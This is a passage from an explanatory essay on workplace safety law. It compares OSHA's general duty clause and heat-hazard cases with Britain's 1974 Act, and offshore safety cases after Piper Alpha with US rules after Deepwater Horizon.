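3. the hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to;
4. a feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

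OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc*, a 2019 decision about heat, adds a fifth requirement, that OSHA show the employer knew of the dangerous condition or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The decision explains that "likely" in the third element refers to how bad an accident would be, not how probable it is. A pressure vessel with a small chance of bursting can meet the third element if a burst would probably kill someone. The first element still requires a "significant risk", which excludes freak combinations of events.

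Together these requirements make the clause much harder to use than its broad wording suggests. Suppose OSHA has an 80% chance of proving each of the five points, and that the points are independent. Its chance of proving all five is about 33% (0.8^5). The odds are better in real cases because one company memo may prove several points at once, but such a memo is unlikely to exist for a new hazard.

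### Why new hazards fall outside the clause

In *National Realty* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington judged whether an industry recognized a hazard by what safety experts familiar with that industry commonly knew. An employer therefore can't escape the duty by staying ignorant of what its peers know. But if the hazard is of a new kind, the experts don't know about it either, so the regulator can't show that it was recognized.

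Something similar happened with microwave popcorn. In 2000 a doctor in Missouri reported a rare and severe lung disease in eight people who had worked at the same popcorn plant. Investigators linked it to vapour from butter flavouring that contained diacetyl, which food regulators considered safe to eat. An inspector visiting the plant in 1995 could have smelled the flavouring, but would have had no industry guideline or expert opinion showing that anyone recognised the danger. OSHA would also have struggled to name a remedy, since nobody had worked out what ventilation or masks the job required.

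Once an industry recognises a hazard, OSHA can act under the general duty clause without first writing a rule. In September 2020 it used the clause to cite the meat company Smithfield over COVID-19 at a plant in South Dakota, about eight months after the first confirmed American case. That was much faster than the nine years it took to list the SARS virus as a select agent, but four workers at the plant had already died, and the proposed penalty was $13,494.

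### Loaders, killer whales and home visits

Since *National Realty*, OSHA has had to identify specific measures an employer should have taken and show that they are feasible and useful. In that case, a construction foreman rode on the running board of a front-end loader despite a company policy against riding on equipment. The engine stalled on a ramp, the foreman jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him and killed him. The court overturned the company's citation because the government had not shown what else the company should have done, such as better training or stricter supervision, or that those steps would have worked. It reasoned that Congress wanted employers to eliminate only preventable hazards, and that no employer can rule out every reckless act.

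In 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld in Florida. OSHA had no standard for working with whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. The same appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, by two votes to one. SeaWorld had special safety rules for Tilikum, who had been involved in the earlier death of another trainer, and the court treated those rules as evidence that the company recognised the hazard. It accepted that SeaWorld could protect its trainers with barriers or a minimum distance.

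That reasoning gives firms an incentive not to investigate or record dangers, because their records can help OSHA prove that they recognized a hazard. The incentive is limited when OSHA can prove recognition from common knowledge in the industry, but OSHA can't do that for a hazard that only one firm is in a position to notice.

Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now on the Supreme Court, dissented in SeaWorld. He argued that Congress never meant the clause to let officials remake sports and entertainment. He thought the majority's reasoning would also allow the Labor Department to forbid punt returns in American football or speeding in NASCAR races.

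The Commission extended the clause to violence by outsiders in *Integra Health Management* (2019). Integra sent a service coordinator to visit clients at home, and in 2012 a client with schizophrenia and a history of violence stabbed her to death. She had recorded after an earlier visit that he made her uncomfortable. The Commission upheld OSHA's citation. Integra's own training materials acknowledged the danger, and OSHA identified precautions the company had not taken.

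OSHA still has no specific standard on workplace violence. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a rule for health care and social assistance among the long-term actions, which the agency does not expect to work on for at least a year. Occupational Health & Safety's *Labor Department Inspector General Office Opens Audit of OSHA Actions* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general opened an audit in November 2026 of how OSHA has handled workplace violence.

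### A death from heat on a mild day

The Commission ruled against OSHA in *Sturgill* four days before it decided *Integra*. On 1 August 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker, whom the decision calls MR, had his first day with a roofing company in Ohio. The company did not know that he had congestive heart failure and hepatitis C. It was about 72°F (22°C) when he started at 6:30 a.m. His foreman gave him the easiest job, pushing scraps of old roofing into a dumpster, and encouraged the crew to use the ice, water and shade. MR collapsed at about 11:40, when it was 82°F (28°C). His core temperature in hospital was 105.4°F, and he died of complications from heat stroke three weeks later.

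OSHA cited the company for exposing its crew to "excessive heat". A judge upheld the citation, but the Commission vacated it by two votes to one.

The majority found no proof of a hazard. OSHA had relied on a National Weather Service chart based on the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity. The crew's readings fell into the chart's lowest warning band, "caution", for at most two of the five hours. The chart's warnings apply to prolonged exposure or strenuous activity, and OSHA had offered no evidence of what "prolonged" meant. OSHA's medical expert added 7.5°F for sunshine without explaining how he chose that figure. The majority also refused to infer a hazard from MR's death, because his illnesses might have made him unusually vulnerable, and laws against age and disability discrimination had prevented the company from asking about them.

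OSHA also failed to prove its case on the remedy. It had suggested five measures, including a plan to acclimatise new workers and a formal schedule of rest breaks. The majority read these as alternatives, so the company needed to have adequately adopted only one. It found that OSHA had not shown that the company's efforts on three of them were inadequate. For example, OSHA said that MR should have spent less time on the roof but never said how much less.

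Heather MacDougall, the Commission's chairman, went further in a separate opinion. MacDougall thought that the meaning of "excessive heat" shifted too much to give employers fair notice of what to do, and that such heat was a risk inherent in outdoor work. The dissenting commissioner, Cynthia Attwood, would have upheld the citation.

After *Sturgill*, OSHA can still use the general duty clause against heat hazards, and it would have had a stronger case on a 100°F afternoon. The decision is more troubling for hazards that harm people in conditions most would consider safe. Without an agreed threshold, OSHA has to establish one through expert evidence in each case, and the employer can challenge every step.

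### From citations to a heat standard

OSHA has continued to cite employers for heat hazards. Sidley's *Hot Off the Press* (2026) describes a revised inspection programme that gives priority to workplaces where heat has sickened or killed someone, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031* (2026) reports that the programme has been extended. But inspections rarely lead to citations. In a little over two years to mid-2024, OSHA carried out nearly 5,000 heat inspections, which produced only several dozen general duty citations. Inspectors far more often sent letters of advice, which carry no penalty. It is much harder to find figures on how many general duty citations, for heat or any other hazard, are upheld when employers contest them.

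A specific standard would remove much of the argument about proof. Garza (2026), in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*, explains that OSHA's proposed heat rule would require safety plans that take effect at a heat index of 80°F, with further measures at 90°F. The proposal also covers acclimatisation, which matters because about three-quarters of workplace heat deaths occur in the first week on the job.

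The heat index on MR's roof reached about 85°F, so the proposal's first trigger would have applied. His employer would have had to either limit his first day in the heat to a fifth of a normal shift or apply the precautions for hotter days, including a paid 15-minute break at least every two hours. OSHA could have checked either against a timesheet, without a medical expert.

Numeric triggers also have weaknesses. *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (Toviawou, 2026) compares Las Vegas at 111°F with Orlando at 97°F on the same July day. The heat index put both cities in the same warning band, but which workers were in greater danger depends on the measure used. Wet bulb globe temperature, an alternative measure, also accounts for sun and wind. Diver's distinction between two kinds of error applies here because a fixed trigger reduces disputes about individual cases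 but can draw the line in the wrong place for everyone.

| Date | Step towards a heat standard |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The government's workplace safety research institute recommends a standard |
| October 2021 | OSHA begins the rulemaking |
| August 2024 | OSHA publishes the proposed standard |
| October 2025 | Comments after the public hearings close |
| December 2026 | Planned date for a supplementary proposal |
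| October 2027 | Planned date for final action |

AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026) gives the two planned dates. If OSHA meets them, about 55 years will have passed since the first recommendation. Employers have had a general duty to protect workers throughout that time, and scientists have understood heat stroke for even longer.

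Congress may stop the rule first. In July 2026, a House committee approved H.R. 6213 on a party-line vote. The bill would prohibit OSHA from finalising or enforcing the proposed standard or anything substantially similar, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Its sponsor, Mark Messmer, called the standard "rigid" and redundant because states can write their own rules. Garza points out that Texas and Florida have instead barred their cities and counties from writing such rules. DLA Piper (2026) notes that OSHA's present power to cite employers for heat hazards does not depend on the proposed rule, so that power should remain even if the bill passes.

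### Should the duty cover risks that are part of the job?

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to narrow the clause itself. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause*, an employer would not have to remove a hazard arising from an inherently risky activity if it met three conditions:

1. the activity is an essential part of what people in a professional or performance-based occupation do;
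2. nobody could eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity;
3. the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard without changing the nature of the activity.

The proposal gives an open list of sectors where exceptions to a general duty might apply, including live entertainment, animal handling, professional sport, motorsport, combat training and some kinds of journalism.

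OSHA adopted Kavanaugh's reasoning from the SeaWorld dissent and added the newer argument that broad use of the general duty clause against whole sports or forms of entertainment could violate the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in 2022 when it blocked OSHA's rule that large employers require COVID-19 vaccination or testing.

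Public Citizen replied that the doctrine is for extraordinary cases and that this one hardly qualifies, because OSHA itself expected the change to affect only about 514 employers. OSHA estimated savings of about $1,000 per employer, or $514,000 a year in total, though both figures rely heavily on guesswork. The agency was partly concerned about how far a future administration might take the power, and estimates of the current effect can't resolve that concern. But the SeaWorld majority answered the argument about Congress by noting that lawmakers could have exempted dangerous performances from the Act and did not.

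The critics' other main objection was that OSHA left the key terms undefined. Public Citizen asked whether working in the heat is integral to performing on an outdoor stage, and whether rest, water and shade would fundamentally alter the performance. In the SeaWorld case, whether a barrier fundamentally alters the activity depends on how the activity is defined, because a barrier leaves a whale show largely intact but eliminates close contact between trainers and whales.

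The proposal drew 865 comments. J. J. Keller's summary of the July 2026 agenda still listed it at the proposed stage, with a public hearing due in August. But the official schedule, *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* by the head of OSHA (Keeling, 2026), lists four hearings, none of them about the general duty clause.

### Britain's broader duty

Britain, by contrast, adopted its general duty after more than a century of detailed factory and mining laws. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review them. At the time, work accidents killed about 1,000 people a year. The committee's 1972 report found that seven inspectorates were enforcing nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations. It concluded that there was "too much law", that the law was out of date and hard to understand,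 and that it encouraged employers to see safety as the inspectors' job. The statutes did not protect millions of workers, including many in schools and hospitals, because their type of workplace was not listed.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed most of the committee's advice. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the business may affect. Neither section limits the duty to "recognised" hazards or to those likely to cause death or serious harm. Detailed regulations and codes of practice supplement these duties. Britain later based its offshore safety law on the same Act.

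The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a rock fall that killed a miner in an underground roadway. Lord Justice Asquith said that the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and must do so before any accident. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown that the cost of supporting the roadway was out of proportion to the danger.

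Suppose a guard rail would prevent injuries worth £20,000 over its lifetime. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to £20,000 on it. If a court thought costs became grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the employer would have to spend up to £60,000. British courts have never fixed a multiple, so an employer can't be sure whether it must pay for a precaution when the cost is close to the limit.

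In the Science Museum case, inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling towers in London. The museum argued that prosecutors had to prove the bacteria had escaped into the air where passers-by could inhale them. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1993 and upheld the conviction. It held that "risk" means a possibility of danger, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had breathed in the bacteria or fallen ill.

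### When the employer has to prove its case

Once prosecutors have shown that an employer exposed someone to a risk, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

| | US general duty clause | British 1974 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | OSHA proves a significant risk | Prosecutors prove a real risk |
| Knowledge | OSHA proves that the employer or industry recognised the hazard | No separate element, but courts consider whether the risk was foreseeable |
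| Severity | OSHA proves that death or serious harm was the likely result | Lesser injuries count |
| Remedy | OSHA identifies a feasible measure and shows that it would work | The employer proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable |

*R v Chargot* (2008), a case similar to *National Realty*, shows the difference. A dumper truck tipped over on a farm in Lancashire and buried its driver under a load of earth. The employer complained that prosecutors had never specified what it had done wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that they did not have to, although the same omission had been enough to defeat the American government in *National Realty*.

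A British court might still have acquitted the Ohio roofing company, which had provided water and shade and given MR light work. But the company would have had to show that a shorter first shift was not reasonably practicable. The case would not have ended just because OSHA failed to say how many hours were safe.

Reversing the burden of proof can be unfair, especially because breach of the British duty is a crime. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that section 40 is compatible with the presumption of innocence. It reasoned that the employer has chosen to run the business and usually knows far more than the prosecutor about what precautions were possible. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's main workplace safety regulator, has reported conviction rates above 90% in recent years. It selects which cases to prosecute and many defendants plead guilty, so the burden of proof can explain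 only part of that figure.

British law also has trouble covering hazards that nobody has imagined. In *Chargot* the judges said that the Act does not cover trivial or fanciful risks, and later courts have considered whether a risk was foreseeable when deciding if the Act covers it. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil case under an older factory statute, the Supreme Court declined to hold knitwear companies liable for noise levels that official guidance at the time treated as acceptable.

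Regulations first made in 1992 explicitly require British employers to make a suitable assessment of the risks their work creates, which inspectors can check before anyone is hurt. This duty helps most when a hazard is known but that knowledge has not reached the workplace, as with the reactive chemicals whose dangers were already in the literature. It would have done little for the popcorn workers in 1995, because even a conscientious assessor would have found that butter flavouring was safe to eat.

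## Did safety cases offshore handle unforeseen hazards better than prescriptive rules?

Britain's 1974 Act has applied offshore, at least in part, since 1977. Oil companies therefore already had a general duty to protect their workers when fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, killing 167 people. They also had to follow prescriptive rules on equipment and procedures. After the fire, Britain replaced most of those rules with safety cases. The United States kept its prescriptive rules and added to them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, so the two approaches can be roughly compared.

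### Britain's first offshore rules

In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in the North Sea and 13 people died. No safety statute covered the rig. Each company's licence required it to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister had told companies to follow an industry code.

Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, describes how long detailed offshore safety rules took to appear. Parliament passed an Act in 1971 and left the details to regulations, which it expected officials to update quickly as technology changed. Officials took until 1980 to issue all 11 sets. The first set to deal with the substance of health and safety came out in 1976, more than ten years after the Sea Gem sank. Rules on well control (preventing blowouts) came last, when several of the largest fields were already producing.

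The Department of Energy enforced these rules and the general duty, and also issued drilling licences. A government committee noticed in 1980 that the two systems of law were inconsistent but left both in place.

### How Piper Alpha burned

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Its designers meant it to produce oil. Occidental, the operator, later added gas-processing equipment beside the control room and beneath the living quarters. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, give the most likely sequence of events on 6 July 1988, based on the findings of the public inquiry:

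1. Workers had shut down one of two pumps that handled condensate, a liquid made up mainly of propane. Under a separate permit, they had also removed its pressure relief valve and fitted a metal plate over the opening, without testing it for leaks.
2. At about 21:45 the other pump stopped. The night shift could not restart it and tried to bring the first one back. They knew about the planned maintenance on the pump, but apparently not about the missing valve. Permits for unfinished work were in another office, filed by trade and not by location.
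3. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded at about 22:00. As little as 30 kg may have escaped. The blast disabled the control room and the radio room, and broke a pipe that started an oil fire.
4. The fire pumps did not start. Staff usually kept them on manual, so that the pumps would not suck in divers, and smoke and flames now blocked the way to the controls.
5. Two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline for up to an hour. Some of it flowed back to Piper Alpha and burned underneath the gas pipelines.
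6. At about 22:20 the gas pipeline from Tartan burst and released about three tonnes of gas a second. Two more gas pipelines burst within the next hour.
7. The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 men were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea.

Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two members of a rescue boat's crew also died. Smoke inhalation killed 109 of the victims.

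| Link in the chain | Regulations on the subject | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing valve | Operational safety (1976) | Trades and shifts did not share information about permits |
| Position of the gas plant | Construction and survey (1974) | Nobody effectively reviewed the fire design when gas added a risk of explosion |
| Fire pumps | Fire-fighting equipment (1978) | The pumps were on manual |
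| Fuel from other platforms | Emergency pipeline valves (1989, after the fire) | Oil flowed back and gas pipelines burst |
| Escape | Emergency procedures (1976), life-saving appliances (1977) | Smoke and fire put the helideck and lifeboats out of use |

The rules addressed most of the items that failed, but only one at a time. No rule required anyone to work out what would happen if an explosion disabled the control room while the fire pumps were on manual and other platforms were still pumping. Of the five ways a hazard can escape a rule, the main one at Piper Alpha was a combination of known hazards, at least one of them well known. According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha*, the judge who led the inquiry recalled in 2018 that earlier reports had warned of such a fire.

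The quickest remedy was a prescriptive rule. In 1989 the government required emergency valves on pipelines, about four years before the first safety case regulations took effect. Such a rule can work quickly when investigators already know which part to fix.

### Lord Cullen's diagnosis

Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the inquiry and published its report in November 1990. He found that Occidental had a superficial attitude to the risk of a major emergency and that its staff often ignored the permit system. A rigger's death on the platform in September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in permits and shift handovers. The death led to a prosecution, as The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* recounted, but Occidental did not fix the weaknesses.

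Cullen also criticised the regulator, whose inspections in 1987 and 1988 he considered "superficial to the point of being of little use" (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). Inspectors had looked at the platform's condition without effectively assessing how Occidental managed safety.

The report's criticism of prescriptive rules had two parts. Such rules encouraged companies to aim for compliance instead of studying the dangers of their own workplaces, and they were poorly suited to risks that arise when components interact. The 106 recommendations included these:

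- the operator of every installation should submit a safety case to the regulator;
- rules that set goals should replace prescriptive ones as far as possible;
- the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) should take over from the Department of Energy;
- every installation should have a temporary safe refuge, where people can shelter while they organise an escape;
- operators should audit their own safety management, and the regulator should check the audits.

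The government accepted them all. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1991), the energy secretary, John Wakeham, argued that officials could not write a rule for every situation offshore, and that trying to would obstruct new safety techniques.

### How a safety case works

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 took effect in May 1993. After November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case.

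1. *Identify the major hazards.* The operator must find every hazard that could cause a major accident. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, reproduce the 1992 definition of a major accident. It listed fires, explosions, releases of dangerous substances, serious structural damage, helicopter collisions and certain diving accidents. It ended with any other work event that killed or seriously injured five or more people, so even this regime began with a list, though one with a catch-all at the end.
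2. *Assess the risks.* The operator estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it could harm. For complicated hazards this usually means quantified risk assessment, which puts numbers on both.
3. *Reduce the risks.* The operator must show that each risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
4. *Verify independently.* Since 1996 operators have had to arrange for independent specialists to check safety-critical elements, meaning the parts whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse.
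5. *Obtain acceptance.* HSE assesses the case and can refuse it. Some companies objected that this went further than the rules for chemical plants onshore. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, replied that onshore reports merely had to give information, while an offshore case had to demonstrate that the operator's arrangements were adequate. Barrell was then head of HSE's offshore division.
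6. *Follow and revise it.* An operator that breaks the procedures in its own safety case can face prosecution. The 1992 regulations required a new submission every three years. Regulations of 2005 replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years, and HSE must still accept any material change.

The general duty had already formally applied to Piper Alpha. Safety cases added the requirement that a company make its safety argument before operating, to a regulator that could reject it.

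The regulator needed more people to do this. Barrell reported that HSE's offshore division had grown from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. It was aiming for about 400 by 1994, and its annual budget was due to rise from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

### One hazard worked through

Smoke killed most of the people who died on Piper Alpha, so an operator has to show that its refuge would keep smoke out for long enough. HSE has published a method that starts with a pressure test to measure how leaky the refuge is. Engineers use the result to calculate how fast outside air would get in, how much gas would build up and how it would affect the people inside.

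In a simple model, the smoke concentration inside a refuge after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*nt*) times the concentration outside, where *n* is the number of times an hour that outside air replaces the air in the refuge. After one hour, a refuge with half an air change an hour would have 39% of the outside concentration, and a tighter one with a tenth of an air change would have about 10%.

The operator then has to decide whether better seals are worth the money. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers expect a fire to surround the refuge with smoke once in 2,000 years. They think the leaky refuge would fail in one in four such fires, killing 40 people, and that better seals would cut this to one in 20.

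Leaky refuge: 1/2,000 × 1/4 × 40 = 0.005 expected deaths a year

Sealed refuge: 1/2,000 × 1/20 × 40 = 0.001 expected deaths a year

Over 20 years the seals would prevent 0.08 expected deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £160,000. If costs become grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the operator must spend up to £480,000, so it would have to buy seals costing £300,000. But if the engineers expect the fire only once in 10,000 years, the limit falls to £96,000 and the operator can leave the refuge as it is. There is little good data on such rare fires, so the decision may depend on the engineers' judgement, which an HSE assessor needs to challenge.

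A good refuge protects people from smoke whatever started the fire, even if nobody had identified the cause. Such protection is probably the most useful thing a safety case can provide against unforeseen hazards, though the same refuge would be little help if the platform capsized.

### Prescription moved into standards and guidance

New regulations replaced most of the old prescriptive ones between 1995 and 1998. Paterson found that the new regulations set goals for the important questions but kept some prescriptive elements. Much of the old detail survived in industry standards, official guidance and approved codes of practice. A company can depart from guidance if it can defend its own method, but following the guidance is usually easier. The freedom a safety case offers therefore matters most for unusual installations.

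The regulations have also become more detailed again. Thompson and Taylor counted 17 safety case regulations in 1992 and 41 in 2015. Operators must also show in their safety cases that they comply with related rules, including some on windows, lavatories and room temperature.

The 2015 version expanded the definition of a major accident to include serious environmental damage resulting from a safety accident. It followed a European directive passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the United States. For the previous 22 years, a blowout that polluted the sea but put nobody in danger could have fallen outside the definition, although other laws dealt with oil pollution.

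### Did British platforms become safer?

The most detailed early evidence comes from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which brought together five studies, two by HSE and three by researchers from Aberdeen University.

| Study | Evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' views | 78 interviews at 25 companies | Broad support, with complaints about paperwork |
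| Workers' views | 1,102 questionnaires | 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks |
| Costs | Data from oil and drilling companies | About £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995 |
| HSE's assessments | Records to March 1995 | 13 problems that companies had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 that might have prevented it |
| Predicted risk | 13 safety cases | Expected deaths fall from 4 a year to 1.19 |

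The last finding is a predicted reduction of about 70%. The figures came from safety cases that companies had written to persuade HSE, and they depend on the companies completing their planned improvements. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

HSE acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of the regulations from everything else that followed Piper Alpha. Nine of the 21 oil and drilling companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report. One respondent called the regulations a "happy coincidence", because the company was changing its management anyway. Over a fifth of the workers surveyed believed HSE wrote the safety cases, which suggests that many had little to do with preparing them.

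Data on oil and gas leaks cover a longer period. HSE recorded more than 100 major or significant leaks a year in the late 1990s. The number had fallen to 61 in the year to March 2009 but rose to 85 the following year. Companies then set out to halve leaks within three years and came close. The safety case regulations stayed the same while leaks rose and then fell, so management effort, maintenance and the age of equipment must explain much of the change.

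Deaths are even harder to interpret. Since 1993 no fire, explosion or structural failure on a British installation has killed ten or more people. There had been two such accidents, on the Sea Gem and Piper Alpha, in the roughly 24 years of offshore drilling up to 1988. If they had continued at the same rate, the chance of 33 years without one would be about 6%:

e^(−33 × 2/24) ≈ 0.06

If only Piper Alpha counts as a comparable disaster, the chance rises to about 25%. The record is encouraging, but luck could explain it. Newer platforms and the pipeline valves of 1989 may also have helped. HSE's main count of offshore deaths excludes those on helicopter flights, including the 16 people killed in April 2009 on the way back from a BP platform.

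The regulations applied to every British installation, so there was no comparison group. Neither the 1995 studies nor the later data can show how many lives safety cases saved.

### When the document and the equipment diverge

HSE inspected about 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 because it feared that ageing equipment was deteriorating. Each installation needed an accepted safety case to operate. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* explains that officials gave each installation a traffic-light grade on each topic. According to Paterson, the main structures and main equipment containing oil and gas were in reasonable condition, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. Companies struggled to keep track of defective equipment and overdue maintenance.

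A safety case also failed outside the British oil industry. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss and reported in 2009 that the design had been dangerous for decades, partly because of later modifications. The manufacturer BAE Systems, the defence company QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the accident. Haddon-Cave considered this the best chance to find the flaw, but they missed it, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe.

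The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", shortening them, and having people who know the equipment do more of the work. That advice also fits Piper Alpha, where operators added gas equipment to a platform designed for oil without properly reconsidering the dangers.

In August 2009 a well blew out at Montara, off north-western Australia, and leaked oil and gas for more than ten weeks, though everyone escaped. Australia required safety cases for offshore installations, but a separate authority, the Northern Territory's resources department, approved the plans for the well. A public inquiry found that the company had not properly tested the cement at the bottom of the well, and that officials had approved its plans with too little scrutiny. An installation's safety case is a weak safeguard if a different regulator oversees the most dangerous decisions.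 Australia later made the safety regulator responsible for wells too.

Thompson and Taylor, both safety consultants, write that safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages have gradually become documents for the regulator's specialists and are of little use to offshore workers. Companies that once used the process to question a design may now treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Thompson and Taylor still think that writing a safety case during design reduces risk, and they propose a shorter version for the workforce.

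### Three critics and the replies to them

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod review strongly supports this criticism.

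The usual reply is that an independent assessor should try to defeat the argument. HSE's assessors did find faults. They raised hundreds of objections, and about 40% of those in a sample concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. But an assessor starts from the company's own account and may be no better than the company at thinking of hazards missing from it. A regulator can combine Leveson's advice with a safety case by requiring the operator to record how it tried to prove its own argument wrong.

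The American law professor Rena Steinzor worried about secrecy and weak regulators. Safety cases are mostly private, whereas American agencies normally make safety rules in public, where residents and campaigners can object. Under safety cases, a regulator also needs enough experts to challenge each company, and before Deepwater Horizon the American offshore regulator had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Steinzor suggested that BP's experience with safety cases in Britain had contributed to its attitude to risk in the Gulf.

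The objection about secrecy could be met fairly simply by publishing safety cases without trade secrets and security details. On capacity, Paterson agreed that safety cases need a strong regulator but argued that prescriptive rules need an even stronger one, because officials would have to work out every detail of a complex industry themselves instead of looking for what a company has missed. This answers the objection in principle, but an agency with too few experts could still approve cases it does not understand.

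Charles Woolfson, a labour researcher at Glasgow University, thought that the industry had too much influence over the new system. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, he reported that 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly during a shutdown of Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. The industry had helped to shape the reforms. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* noted that the operators' association had itself put two of the ideas to the inquiry. Workers had less influence, and MPs said in the 1991 debate that contract workers who asked about safety risked having "not required back" put on their files.

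In 1992 Parliament protected safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job, and the 2005 regulations required companies to describe in the safety case how they had consulted workers. The earlier system was also open to industry influence. Two members of the 1980 committee had warned that the Department of Energy and the companies might belong to the same "closed groups". Woolfson's criticism is a good reason to want an independent regulator and protected workers, but it does not show that companies would find prescriptive rules harder to influence.

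### Deepwater Horizon and the American rules

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded. The accident killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it. The crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the well, a procedure called a negative pressure test, but misread the result. Federal rules did not require this test or explain how to do it, although it was familiar in the industry. The rules did require a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades designed to close a well in an emergency, but it also failed. Investigators concluded that its blades could not cut the drill pipe cleanly because the pipe had bent out of position.

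A safety case might have required BP to explain how it would test the cement and what it would do if the blowout preventer failed. But that might not have been enough, since bad cement and missed warnings had caused a blowout at Montara eight months earlier, in a country that used safety cases. Paterson reports that British MPs who examined the question in 2011 preferred their own system to the American one. They still worried that the industry was responding to disasters instead of planning for unlikely but severe ones.

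The presidential commission on the spill recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. The government adopted part of this approach in October 2010, when it required every operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), which includes hazard analysis, control of changes and regular audits. Officials also tightened the prescriptive rules and made the negative pressure test compulsory, about six months after the accident.

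| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Part of the safety case | Part of the SEMS programme |
| Approval | HSE must accept the safety case before operations start | No approval of the SEMS programme as a whole, though wells need permits |
| Legal test | Operator shows that risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Operator follows detailed rules and works in a "safe and workmanlike manner" |
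| Independent checks | Specialists verify safety-critical elements | Auditors check SEMS, and outside specialists check some equipment |

American officials have revised the detailed well-control rules several times since 2016. The *Regulatory Tracker* kept by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme shows that officials loosened the rules in 2019, after reports that 1,700 waivers had been granted from the old version. So many waivers suggest that the rules fitted many wells poorly, or that the agency was too willing to relax them. The government tightened the rules again in 2023.

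In February 2026 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) proposed further, narrower changes in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). In a letter to tribal nations, BSEE (2026) said the changes would alter how companies report and investigate equipment failures, but not how blowout preventers must perform.

The SEMS rule is also slow to be updated. It incorporates the third edition of an industry standard, and BSEE (2025) was still planning to replace that with the fourth edition, which came out in 2019. The planned revision would also cover cybersecurity for the systems that control offshore equipment. In Britain, an operator should have to address cyberattacks in its safety case as soon as it becomes clear that one could cause a major accident, without waiting for a new rule. This is an advantage of safety cases, provided that someone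 at the company or HSE thinks of the hazard.

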